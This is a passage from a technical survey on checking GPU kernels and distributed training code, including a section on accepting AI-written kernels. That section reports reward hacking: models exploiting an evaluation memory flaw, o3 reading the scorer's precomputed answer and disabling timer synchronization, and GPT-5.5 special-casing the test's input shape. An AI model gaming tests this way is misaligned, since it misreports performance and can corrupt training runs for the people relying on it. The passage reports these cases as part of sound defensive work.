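Volta, Racer and SentryWard all treat floating-point values as exact real numbers, so they can miss failures such as overflow. In its softmax example, Volta correctly proves that a simple kernel and a version with a running maximum are mathematically equal. If all four inputs are 100, each output should be 0.25, which is what the running-maximum version returns. The simple kernel computes e¹⁰⁰, which is too large for FP32, and then divides infinity by infinity to get NaN. Volta also treats conversion between number formats as having no effect, so a kernel that needlessly rounded its data to a lower precision could pass.

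Driscoll and colleagues chose real arithmetic because most optimized kernels regroup sums, so a checker that required identical floating-point results would reject them. Some proofs written with the help of AI cover floating point, but with the tools described here, engineers still need numerical tests to find correct formulas that round badly. Proofs can catch errors that these tests miss, such as the wrong formula in FlagGems' InstanceNorm, whose effect is smaller than the tests' tolerance.

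Each equivalence proof also covers only one set of shapes and launch settings. The xFormers kernel whose 16-bit count overflowed on inputs longer than 32,767 could be proved correct for a length of 4,096. This limit matters less for layers whose shapes stay the same throughout training, because an engineer can check each shape the run will use. In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of tokens reaching an expert can change with every batch, so the list of shapes may be very long. Larger shapes can also take longer to check. With SentryWard, making the output eight times as wide changed the checking time by less than 10% for three common kinds of kernel, but the time rose at least in proportion to the length of the sums.

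The tools analyze kernels using a model of the GPU that their developers wrote. Wu and colleagues based SentryWard's model on their reading of NVIDIA's PTX documentation, and it assumes that every write is immediately visible to all threads. On a real GPU, a write can take longer to become visible, and programmers control this with instructions called fences. SentryWard does not check fences, so it could approve a kernel that lacks one it needs. The same gap makes its barrier deletions a little less safe than they appear, because a barrier can also make earlier writes visible to other threads.

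An equivalence proof shows that a kernel is correct only if its reference is correct. If an engineer leaves the scale factor out of both the attention kernel and the reference, the two are equal and both are wrong. Vu and Tan had an AI agent draft some of their references. They compared other kernels with the same kernel in a different configuration, which can't reveal a mistake that both configurations share.

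None of the three equivalence checkers examines the machine code that runs on the chip. They stop at PTX, and NVIDIA's compiler then reorders instructions and assigns registers. In the CUTLASS case the compiler happened to hide a fault, but a compiler bug could also add one to a proved kernel. The checkers may have bugs of their own, since the Agda proof covers a simplified language and not Volta's code. It therefore makes sense to run the ordinary tests on proved kernels too, with the same GPU type and compiler version as the training run. The proofs also cover only a single GPU's work, so engineers need other methods to show that thousands of ranks together compute the original model.

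## Accepting kernels written by AI

A language model can now write a GPU kernel from a few lines of PyTorch, usually inside a program that tests the result and asks for improvements. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, describe an early system of this kind from Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo:

1. A language model translates a PyTorch operation into a CUDA kernel.
2. The system compiles the kernel and compares its output with PyTorch's. If either step fails, another model summarizes the error and the first one tries again.
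3. When a kernel passes, the system times it and asks several models for faster versions. It shows them up to five earlier kernels, from slowest to fastest, and measurements of how they used the GPU.
4. It tests and times the new versions, saves the results and returns to step 3.

One kernel took less than two hours and cost about $15 in model fees. The test results can also serve as a reward for training the model. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) mentions Kevin, a model trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and fast kernels.

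A programmer who writes a single kernel will rarely exploit a flaw in the test by accident, but an AI search loop tries dozens of kernels and keeps the fastest one that passes. Suppose 1 in 100 candidates passes the test without doing the work. A search over 40 candidates then has a 33% chance of including at least one, and that candidate will probably win because skipping a computation is faster than doing it. Training makes the problem worse because the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward, including exploiting flaws in the test. Researchers call this reward hacking.

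### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on Hackster.io. The company's paper, dated February 20, 2025, reported a median speed-up of only 1.52 times on the 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks where the system matched or beat PyTorch. A few operations appeared to run more than 50 times faster.

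A Twitter user called main_horse then tested some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. This can happen when a reused output buffer still holds PyTorch's answer. By February 24, Sakana had admitted the problem. It said the exploit occurred in "a number of cases," which the corrected paper describes as a small percentage. The company also made its evaluation code stricter.

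Seven months later, the company published a new system and a harder benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The system's average speed-up was 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but 1.49 times when the team left out the tasks with known loopholes. Some exploits had produced fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

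Kernels with ordinary bugs also passed the tests. Biberstein and colleagues checked 6,988 kernels from Sakana's first system that had passed KernelBench's test and found that 600 were wrong. Their tool could not determine whether another 3,047 were correct, so the 600 are about 15% of the kernels for which it gave a result. Of the 600, 226 computed the wrong function, 220 had faulty synchronization, 81 misused memory and 73 misused the instructions that pass values between the threads of a warp. NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer flagged only 295 of the 600.

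One of these kernels takes the smallest of 16 values at each position, sums these minimums along a column and applies GELU, a function that is almost zero for inputs below about −3. A loop condition that should have been `s >= 32` was `s > 32`, so the kernel left out half of the column. On the benchmark's random data, even half a column sums to between −10 and −4, so GELU turns both the right and wrong sums into almost zero. The test allowed errors of up to 0.01, and the error never exceeded 0.0005 across 400,000 sampled outputs. Inputs with larger positive values would reveal the bug.

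### How models exploited the tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noted flaws in about 40 of KernelBench's tasks, according to Lange and colleagues. Some had outputs so small that rounding error could dominate them, and others had outputs that barely changed with the inputs.

Other exploits used the scoring program. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast Triton kernel. Its code searched the running Python program for the answer the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the synchronization that makes a timer wait for the GPU to finish.

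*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler case. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, but the benchmark's test inputs all lay between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged if the input had the exact shape used in the test, 4,096 × 393,216, and ran a correct kernel for any other shape. This gave an apparent speed-up of 374 times on the test.

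Sakana's harder benchmark tests several shapes and the backward pass, but trying other shapes would not catch this kernel. Zhang and colleagues kept the shape and changed the values, multiplying the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. In 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one of seven models wrote a kernel that passed the original test but failed at least one of the new ones. Some of these failures were ordinary bugs. One GPT-5.5 kernel computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which loses precision when the two are close. It passed the original test but was off by up to 0.236 on the tripled inputs.

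Reviewing the code can catch exploits that pass the tests. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after the stricter tests. Both models flagged the same six, and people confirmed four as exploits. When the team removed the test inputs from the instructions and had those kernels rewritten, the exploits disappeared. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) applies a similar review to Sakana's archive, rejecting any kernel that games the task or merely calls PyTorch and moving on to the next-fastest.

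Sometimes the task itself is flawed. One KernelBench task takes the largest number in each row and then subtracts the mean of that one number, so the answer is always zero. A kernel that returns zeros without reading its input is correct, so even requiring an equivalence proof would not exclude it. Zhang and colleagues dropped three tasks of this kind.

### How often the kernels are correct and fast

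When *KernelBench* (2025) introduced its benchmark, models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks on average. Measured progress since then depends partly on PyTorch's settings. PyTorch leaves TF32 mode off by default for matrix multiplication, so a generated kernel that just calls NVIDIA's library in this faster mode can look like a large improvement, although a user could get the same gain by changing one setting.

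When Zhang and colleagues turned on TF32 for PyTorch and counted only kernels that passed all four sets of inputs, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. The table gives the results for all seven models, tested in May 2026. Each model had five independent attempts per task, and the fastest correct one counted.

| Model | Tasks solved correctly | Tasks faster than PyTorch | Average speed relative to PyTorch |
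|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 53.0% | 0.88× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7% | 51.4% | 0.80× |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 42.9% | 0.48× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 42.1% | 0.60× |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.5% | 40.9% | 0.47× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.3% | 40.5% | 0.57× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.9% | 39.7% | 0.61× |

These models could not revise their code after seeing test results, and newer models have since come out, so a current system that tests and revises its code in a loop should do better. The BF16 results are more relevant to training. On tasks that combine several operations, GPT-5.5's kernels were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch. Matrix multiplication takes less time in BF16, so memory traffic makes up more of the running time, and a fused kernel saves more by avoiding it. But GPT-5.5 solved only 84.5% of these tasks in BF16, compared with 99.0% in FP32.

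KernelBench covers only the forward pass, but training also needs a backward pass to compute gradients. Sakana's second system sped up forward passes by up to 2.5 times but made smaller gains on backward passes, which Lange and colleagues found much harder to optimize.

Developers have published little about AI-written kernels in their own training runs. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made a matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster and cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve only searched for better tile sizes and did not change the mathematical operation, so its change was much easier to accept than a new kernel would be.

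### Proofs that the model writes itself

Equivalence checkers such as Volta, Racer and SentryWard can analyze a kernel regardless of who wrote it. Another approach is to have the AI system prove its own kernel correct. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step mechanically, so a proof it accepts is just as trustworthy if an unreliable model wrote it. People still have to check that the theorem describes the real kernel and the intended function.

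ProofWright (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo et al., 2025) uses a language model to annotate a kernel with the memory that each thread may read and write. The existing verification tool VerCors uses these annotations to rule out invalid accesses and data races. ProofWright then tries to prove in the proof assistant Rocq that the kernel is equivalent to the PyTorch version. It proved memory and thread safety for 74% of the kernels it generated for KernelBench's single-operation tasks, but equivalence only for some element-wise kernels, in which each output depends on one input.

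*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in ProofWright. It treats numbers as exact reals or integers, and it relies on a language model to translate the kernel into Rocq, so a bad translation could yield a valid proof about a different program. The paper's system uses fixed translation programs to turn the PyTorch code and the CUDA kernel into Lean, and its proofs use FP32 values. An automatic solver tries the equivalence proof first, and an AI agent takes over if the solver fails. VerCors checks memory and thread safety separately. If either proof fails, the system returns the reason to the language model, which can revise the kernel, for up to five rounds.

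The team tried 30 KernelBench tasks with two models. The table shows how many kernels passed both proofs.

| Type of task | Tasks | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element-wise functions | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| Matrix multiplication | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Matrix multiplication plus other operations | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Softmax and norms | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 22 | 11 |

Opus 5 proved equivalence for all 30 tasks but safety for only 23. It completed both proofs for one of the softmax and norm tasks, but in different rounds, so no single kernel had both proofs. A kernel without a safety proof may still be safe. In one matrix multiplication, every memory access was valid from the start, but VerCors could not confirm this until the model specified the buffer sizes.

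The proofs distinguish values that real arithmetic treats as the same. Floating point has both a positive and a negative zero, and PyTorch's ReLU returns positive zero for both. Opus 5 wrote a version that left negative zero unchanged, and Lean rejected it. That difference would rarely matter in training, but the treatment of NaN, which marks an invalid number, can. CUDA's `fmaxf` returns the larger of two numbers and ignores a NaN, so a ReLU built on it would turn a NaN into an ordinary 0. An engineer who relies on NaN as a warning would miss the error.

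The specification for a matrix multiplication includes the order of addition, so it excludes most fast kernels, which regroup their sums. Browne and colleagues say they did not aim for fast kernels. Their proofs also treat functions such as the exponential as unknown symbols, so the proofs hold only if PyTorch and the kernel use the same implementation. GPT-5.6 Terra once substituted CUDA's faster, less accurate exponential, and the system correctly rejected it as a different function. The proofs also depend on the solver and the translation into Lean being correct, and they cover FP32, while most training arithmetic runs in BF16.

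The effort needed to write such proofs is falling quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's account, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, compares this with seL4, an operating-system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size. This claim is narrower than full correctness and easier to state, because "no memory errors" means much the same for every program. A GPU kernel also needs a specification of what it should compute, and its proof must cover thousands of threads.

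### Requiring batch invariance

A batch-invariant kernel gives the same bits for an item even when the rest of the batch changes, which makes results easier to reproduce. A kernel can match its reference within the tolerance and still lack this property. Bao and colleagues found that 19 of 83 published AI-written kernels to which the property applies lacked it. One attention kernel used the batch size to decide how many pieces to split a sum into. By its formula, a long text on its own gets 64 pieces, but the same text in a batch of 66 similar ones gets only one. This changes the order of addition, which can change the last bits.

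Bao and colleagues built BIEvolve, an add-on that makes batch invariance a condition of acceptance during the AI system's search. BIEvolve first reads the source code and rejects a kernel if the batch size affects a protected setting, such as the number of pieces in a sum. After the usual comparison with the reference, it runs one item in several batches and compares the results bit for bit. Only kernels that pass go on to the speed test, and BIEvolve sends the model an explanation of each rejection.

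With BIEvolve added to three kernel-writing systems, the share of correct final kernels with no known violation rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept 91.8% of their average speed-up. Both checks were necessary. On a separate set of 200 kernels, they caught 92% of the violations together, but running different batches alone caught only 55%, probably because some kernels change their behavior only at batch sizes the test did not include.

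### How well kernels suit AI

The case for AI-written kernels rests on how easy they are to check. There is usually a trusted reference to compare against, a test takes seconds or minutes, and speed is a single number, so a system can learn from thousands of attempts without waiting for a person. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark covered Sakana's exploit in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), and still expected at least one AI-built kernel to be in wide use by the end of that year. Faster kernels would also make it cheaper to train the next model, which might write better kernels.

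A reference implementation is only part of a specification, because it doesn't define how much rounding error is acceptable, which inputs matter, or whether the result may depend on the batch. Speedups also need to be measured against a stated baseline, and a faster kernel can use more memory. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch, which could stop a training run whose GPU memory is already nearly full.

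The evidence supports both views. Most of the loopholes were easy to close; negating the test inputs, for example, takes one line of code. BIEvolve's results also suggest that a search optimizes for a strict requirement as readily as it exploits a loose one. But people often noticed a missing requirement only after a model had exploited its absence, which would be too late for a training team.

The team should therefore write down its requirements before the search begins and hide some tests from the model. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures cheating in a similar way, using a set of realistic tasks held back from the agents. Hidden tests stay useful only if the model doesn't see their results. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model told which hidden tests it failed could adjust its output to pass them without fixing the bug.

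The possible gain is often small next to the risk. If a kernel takes up 5% of each training step, making it 1.6 times as fast shortens the step by about 2%, while a wrong gradient can ruin the run. Element-wise functions are the safest place to start. A GELU kernel written by GPT-5.5 ran 8.5 times as fast as PyTorch's step-by-step version and passed all of Zhang and colleagues' tests, and one written by Opus 5 passed both of Browne and colleagues' proofs. PyTorch's compiler can often fuse such operations too, so the team should compare a new kernel against compiled code before accepting it.

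## Checking that the parallel program computes the original model

A training run can compute the wrong result even if every kernel is correct, because the program that splits the model also has to combine the pieces correctly. For every input, the split program must produce the same loss and gradients, apart from rounding, as the undivided model would on a single device with unlimited memory.

### Two small examples

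Suppose a layer multiplies the input (1, 2) by the weights (3, 4) to get 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. With tensor parallelism on two GPUs, one GPU holds the 1 and the 3 and computes 3, while the other holds the 2 and the 4 and computes 8. An all-reduce adds these partial results and gives both GPUs 11. Without the all-reduce, one GPU continues with 3 and the other with 8. If the program runs the all-reduce twice, both get 22. Neither error causes a crash, because each GPU still holds one ordinary number.

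Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, found a repeated all-reduce in software for training DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their system, which Amazon uses to validate training code, showed that one set of weights received 8 times the correct gradient under 8-way tensor parallelism. The Adam optimizer would hide most of this error, as it hides a forgotten division by the number of ranks.

In the other example, a program splits a batch into two micro-batches. The first has 2 tokens with a total loss of 2, and the second has 8 tokens with a total loss of 16. The loss for the whole batch is 18 / 10 = 1.8 per token. If the program averages within each micro-batch first, it gets 1 and 2, and the average of those is 1.5. The gradient is also wrong, because every token should have a weight of 1/10, but each token in the short micro-batch gets 1/4 and each token in the long one gets 1/16.

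### The gradient-accumulation bug

Engineers call this use of micro-batches gradient accumulation. Several widely used libraries averaged the averages this way until October 2024. Someone had noticed the problem in 2021, but it stayed in the code. Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024, when he saw that gradient accumulation gave a higher loss than training on the full batch at once.

In *Bugs in LLM Training*, Daniel and Michael (2024), whose company Unsloth makes software for fine-tuning models, traced why loss curves differed between micro-batch sizes. Many people attributed the gap to rounding error from adding up many gradients, but accumulating in FP32 did not close it. When they removed the division by the number of tokens, the curves for every micro-batch size coincided, which showed that the division caused the gap.

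They also measured the effect on an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of an existing model. With the bug, the distance between its weights and those from full-batch training rose from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of micro-batches grew. They attribute 0.0068 to rounding. Their post includes a proof that the faulty method always gives too high a loss, but the proof assumes that every text has the same total loss. That assumption fails in the example above, where the short micro-batch has the lower loss per token and the faulty result is too low.

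Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) traces the bug in the Transformers library to the default loss function built into each model. This function averaged the loss over the tokens it received, which is correct for a full batch, but the training program called it once per micro-batch and averaged the results. The corrected code sums the token losses and divides by the total number of tokens in all the micro-batches, so the program has to count the tokens first. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (muellerzr, 2024) notes that most training frameworks had serious problems with gradient accumulation.

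The two averages agree if every micro-batch has the same number of tokens. Pretraining runs usually pack documents into sequences of equal length, so the bug probably did most of its harm in fine-tuning, where text lengths vary more. The bug can return when users write their own loss function. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, that function must accept the token count as an argument, or the program divides by the number of micro-batches instead.

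Engineers have to decide whether to divide by the number of tokens or the number of sequences before anyone can check that the program computes the intended average. Fireworks AI, which offers training as a service, divides by tokens by default but lets users divide by sequences.

### Comparing every layer with a single-GPU run

A common way to check a new parallel setup is to compare its loss curve with an older setup's. This is a weak test because the loss varies with the layout even when the code is correct. *AutoParallel* (2026) reports that in an experiment with Llama 3 8B on 32 GPUs, changing only the layout moved the loss by 0.82% on average over the last 100 of 1,000 steps.

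A real bug can take hours to stand out from such variation. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, describe a tensor-parallel program that looked up the wrong vectors for some tokens. Its loss differed from the correct one by 3% only after more than 4,000 steps, which took 6 hours and 40 minutes. Their tool, TTrace (since renamed nnTrace), found the bug in 54 seconds by comparing the intermediate results of a single step:

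1. TTrace runs one training step of the reference implementation on a single GPU. It then repeats the step with tiny random changes to the input, about as large as one BF16 rounding error, and records how much each intermediate tensor moves. These movements set the thresholds.
2. It runs the same step with the split program, using the same starting weights and data.
3. It matches each tensor from the split program with its counterpart in the reference and computes the relative error ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared elements. It reports every tensor whose error is above its threshold.
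4. To find the source, it gives each part of the model the same fresh input in both programs. Errors from earlier layers then cannot spread, and only the faulty part disagrees.

To match tensors, TTrace labels each one with its step, micro-batch, kind and layer name. Pipeline parallelism complicates this because each stage numbers its own layers from 0. If an eight-layer model has two stages of four layers, layer 0 of the second stage is layer 4 of the original. The engineer also supplies a short description of how the program splits each tensor, and TTrace uses it to put the pieces back together. Reassembling the tensors sometimes exposes a bug by itself. If two GPUs should hold identical copies of a result but one holds 3 and the other holds 8, an all-reduce is probably missing.

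A single fixed threshold would not work, because rounding error builds up from layer to layer. Jiang and colleagues prove that in a newly initialized transformer this error grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, since each layer passes on a small disturbance at about its original size. In their experiments with up to 128 layers, rounding errors stayed close to the size of a single BF16 rounding, while two bugs they examined caused errors about 100 times as large.

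The analysis assumes numerically stable arithmetic, so the thresholds may be unreliable for a model like the one in Chen and colleagues' failing BF16 run, where rounding alone badly distorted the gradients.

TTrace detected 14 bugs in Megatron-LM and Transformer Engine, NVIDIA's library of low-precision layers:

| Type | Known | New | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong computation | 6 | 2 | wrong scaling of the loss under context parallelism |
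| Wrong communication | 4 | 0 | FP8 data exchanged in the wrong group of ranks |
| Missing communication | 1 | 1 | router weights not synchronized between ranks |

Jiang and colleagues took the 11 known bugs from public problem reports and chose ones they could reproduce, so finding all 11 does not show how many others would be missed. They found the three new bugs by trying combinations of parallelism on the latest releases, and NVIDIA confirmed all three. One was a wrong gradient in the normalization layers when tensor and context parallelism were both on.

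The reference has to fit on one device, so engineers usually test a smaller version of the model. Before each job, the code in *MoE Pretraining* (2026) trained a tiny model with four processes and with one, and checked that the loss and gradients agreed to within 0.01% in FP32. The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) recommends checking a new layout at small scale first, then gradually increasing the model size, number of devices and batch size.

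### Choosing an independent reference

A single-GPU run in the same framework uses the same model code as the parallel run, so comparing the two won't reveal a mistake in that code. Wen and colleagues therefore compare the framework with the model's official implementation. They run the official implementation in FP32 on a CPU, one document at a time, so that it shares no kernels or parallel code with the program they are testing. To keep the comparison small, they use only the model's first layers, with the real weights.

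Their threshold also comes from measured noise. They measure how much two identical runs differ, and how much the reference changes between BF16 and FP32. A layer's gradient fails if its relative error is more than 4 times the larger of these two differences. The error was at most 3.44 times the noise in runs with no known defect, and at least 4.35 times in runs that failed because of a known defect. The limit of 4 leaves little room on either side, and a defect with a smaller effect could pass.

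This method needs an official implementation that can compute gradients. The library versions that Wen and colleagues tested had none for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so their check of its layers was inconclusive.

### Proving the plan correct

*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name for proving that a parallel plan computes the original model for every input. The tool works with nnScaler, a framework that turns model code written for one GPU into a plan of every operation and data exchange on every GPU.

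TrainVerify turns the original model and the plan into two graphs, in which each node is an operation and each arrow is a tensor. The graphs cover a full training step, including the backward pass, the gradient update and measures such as the gradient norm. TrainVerify then replaces the numbers with symbols that stand for exact real numbers, as the equivalence checkers for kernels do. The framework also supplies a record of how each original tensor relates to its pieces, which may be slices or partial results that must be added together.

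In the first example above, let the input be (x₁, x₂) and the weights (w₁, w₂). The original model computes x₁w₁ + x₂w₂, and each GPU should have this sum after the all-reduce. If the plan lacks the all-reduce, the first GPU has only x₁w₁. A solver then searches for values that make the two expressions differ. They differ when x₂ and w₂ are both 1, so TrainVerify rejects the plan and reports the values as a counterexample.

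A large model has far too many numbers to give each one a symbol. TrainVerify makes the problem smaller in two ways.

**Reduced shapes.** Racer reuses one proof for many cells of a kernel's output. TrainVerify relies on the same regularity to extend a proof for small matrices to large ones, and it calculates the smallest shapes that keep the structure of the plan. A sum must keep at least two terms, because with only one there would be no addition to check. Lu and colleagues prove that the result for two terms extends to any number. Operations that treat their elements differently, such as choosing the highest-scoring experts, need special handling.

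The expression for a whole model would be too long for the solver, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into matching stages. For each pair of stages, it assumes the inputs agree and proves the outputs agree. If every stage passes, so does the whole model. TrainVerify can check many stages at once because it can prove each one without first proving the one before.

Lu and colleagues verified plans for six models on servers with 1 TB of memory:

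| Model | GPUs in the plan | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 512 | 0.5 hours |
| Llama 3 70B | 512 | 7.5 hours |
| Llama 3 405B | 8,192 | 47 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 16B | 128 | 0.5 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 236B | 512 | 3.5 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 2,048 | 31 hours |

These are nnScaler's plans, not the code that Meta and DeepSeek used to train the models. The plan for the largest DeepSeek model only approximates DeepSeek's own layout.

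To test TrainVerify on real bugs, Lu and colleagues recreated 14 from Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and nnScaler in plans for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. It rejected all 14 plans, each within a minute. It also found two new kinds of bug in nnScaler. In one, the plan split a text among GPUs but did not split the table of positions to match, so each GPU treated its piece as the beginning of the text. In the other, the backward pass used tensors that no operation had produced, although this happened not to affect the final code.

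### Faster checks on production graphs

*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, a faster tool. Scalify tracks how each whole tensor in the parallel graph relates to the original, instead of writing out a formula for each element. A tensor may be a full copy, a slice or a partial sum. In the example with 3 and 8, both inputs are slices, so their product is a partial sum, and the all-reduce turns it into a full copy. If the all-reduce is missing and the next operation adds the partial sum to a full copy, no rule covers the combination, and Scalify reports the line of code where this happens.

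It also has to recognize when different operations give the same result, so it uses an e-graph, a data structure that stores equivalent forms of an expression together. Changes in the layout of a tensor need particular care because two operations can produce the same shape with different contents. For example, transposing a matrix with the rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) gives the rows (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), while reshaping it to the same size gives (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). Amazon's attention code had a bug of this kind, which took its developers a long time to find.

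Scalify checked Llama-3.1-405B in 2 minutes and 37 seconds on a 6-core processor with 16 GB of memory. It analyzes repeated layers only once, which saves much of the work. Zulkifli and colleagues contrast this with the days that TrainVerify needs, but TrainVerify covered a full training step on 8,192 GPUs. The graphs Scalify checked were for running a trained model on 32 cores of Amazon's AI chips, with no backward pass. Scalify also does not yet support pipeline or context parallelism.

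Scalify detected 17 of the 19 known bugs that Zulkifli and colleagues recreated. The other two arose outside the graph. Scalify also found five new bugs in two of Amazon's frameworks. The researchers describe it as sound but not complete, so a graph it fails to verify may still be correct. Its soundness depends on 25 general rules that they wrote by hand.

Such rules are hard to write when two frameworks organize the same model differently. Zhan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, built a tool that runs both versions, looks for tensors with matching values, and proposes a rule based on the matches. It then proves the rule with a solver. If a kernel's formula isn't available to the solver, the tool tests the rule on random inputs instead, which gives weaker evidence than a proof. The tool detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 new problems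 in software for running trained models.

### What tests and proofs miss

| Error | One-step comparison with a reference | Proof of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or repeated all-reduce | found if the test uses that form of parallelism | found |
| Fault that needs the full layout | often missed | found |
| Wrong kernel or communication library | found if the reference doesn't share it | missed |
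| Overflow or harmful rounding | found only if large and absent from the reference | missed |
| Wrong training data | missed | missed |
| Wrong starting weights | missed | missed |
| Mistake in the model's definition | missed unless the reference is independent | missed |

A small test can miss an all-reduce over the wrong group. Suppose four GPUs hold two copies of the layer with weights (3, 4). The first pair processes (1, 2) and should get 11, and the second pair processes (5, 6) and should get 39. If the all-reduce covers all four GPUs, each gets 50. A test on two GPUs would pass, because the right group would then include all the GPUs. TrainVerify would reject the four-GPU plan because it checks the groups in the full plan.

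A proof that the plan is correct assumes that every kernel does what its name implies and that the framework follows the plan. For this reason, the framework described in *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) combines two checks. It first checks the layout of every tensor, then runs a training step in both its checking mode and its production mode and compares the gradients.

Both methods give the original and the split program the same tokens, so neither can detect wrong tokens. Of the 61 problems that Wen and colleagues found in three frameworks and five models, 12 arose in preparing the training text, and 11 of those were silent. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the code left the end-of-reply token out of the loss, so the model did not learn when to stop. Wen and colleagues' data check catches this error by comparing every training example with one built from the model's official chat template and tokenizer,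 the program that divides text into tokens.

TTrace and TrainVerify also don't check how a program sets its starting weights. TTrace gives both programs identical weights, and TrainVerify treats weights as symbols that could have any value. Neither would have found the repeated random seed that made Hugging Face restart SmolLM3. Errors can also occur when loading existing weights. In one framework, the code for gpt-oss-20b transposed a matrix in each of 32 experts. The matrices were square, so their shapes stayed the same. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss still fell, and the run passed the checks for stable training. Comparing the loaded weights directly with the original file would catch such an error.

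Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, also complicates numerical tests because the two programs may draw different random numbers. A test has to either turn dropout off, which leaves the dropout code untested, or make both programs use the same random numbers.

The definition of the model can also be wrong, or different from what the team wants. If the original code mistakenly averages the averages of its micro-batches, a perfect parallel copy will repeat the mistake. Sometimes a team changes the computation on purpose. DeepSeek-V3, for example, reduces traffic by limiting how many machines a token's experts can be on. TrainVerify lets the user allow such a change but checks a strict version, so the change itself remains unproved.

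### When to use which

A one-step comparison is the sensible default because it takes minutes, fits on one machine and runs the real kernels. A team should repeat it whenever it changes a kernel, a library or the parallel layout. Eight GPUs are enough to combine two-way data, tensor and pipeline parallelism, and this setup would also expose the wrong group in the four-GPU example. The test should include micro-batches of unequal length, since equal ones would hide the gradient-accumulation bug.

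A proof is most useful before a long run when the team lacks the compute to test the full layout. Two days on a server is little compute compared with weeks on thousands of GPUs. The main obstacle is that TrainVerify needs a graph of the plan and a record of how each tensor was split. Megatron-LM implements parallelism directly in its code and provides neither in the required form. Its users would have to extract the graph and describe the splits themselves, so a numerical comparison is usually more practical for them.

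Engineers don't need a threshold if two versions of a run should agree bit for bit. *OpGuard* describes a system at ByteDance that finds the first operation where two such runs differ. Engineers first have to control the harmless differences between the runs. The system has helped diagnose more than twenty production problems, including races in kernels.

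## Making a run repeatable bit for bit

Comparing two runs bit for bit only helps if the training program gives the same bits when nothing has changed, and by default it usually doesn't. Two runs with the same code, data and GPUs soon differ in their last digits, and the differences grow. If training is deterministic, engineers can change one thing, repeat the run and know that the change caused any difference. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the developers say they want determinism to debug hardware and software and to trace sudden jumps in the loss to a numerical cause. ByteDance also replays suspicious steps to look for defective GPUs. Deterministic training is becoming standard practice in industry, according to *DASH* (2026), which presents a faster way to compute attention deterministically.

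### Where the differences come from

| Source | What changes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic additions | the order in which threads add to one memory cell | store partial sums separately, add them in a fixed order |
| Number of GPUs | how the program groups a sum | use the same grouping for any number of GPUs |
| Batch size | which kernel runs, or how it splits a sum | fix the kernel and its settings |
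| Random numbers | starting weights, dropout | save the seeds and the generator's state |
| Data order after a restart | which examples come next | save the data loader's position and shuffling order |
| GPU type or software version | the instructions that do the arithmetic | keep both the same |

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) reviews earlier work that separates randomness in the software, such as seeds, shuffling and dropout, from differences in the arithmetic. The software randomness is easier to control because a program can save and restore its state. If a checkpoint holds only the model and optimizer, the restarted run may repeat some examples or skip others.

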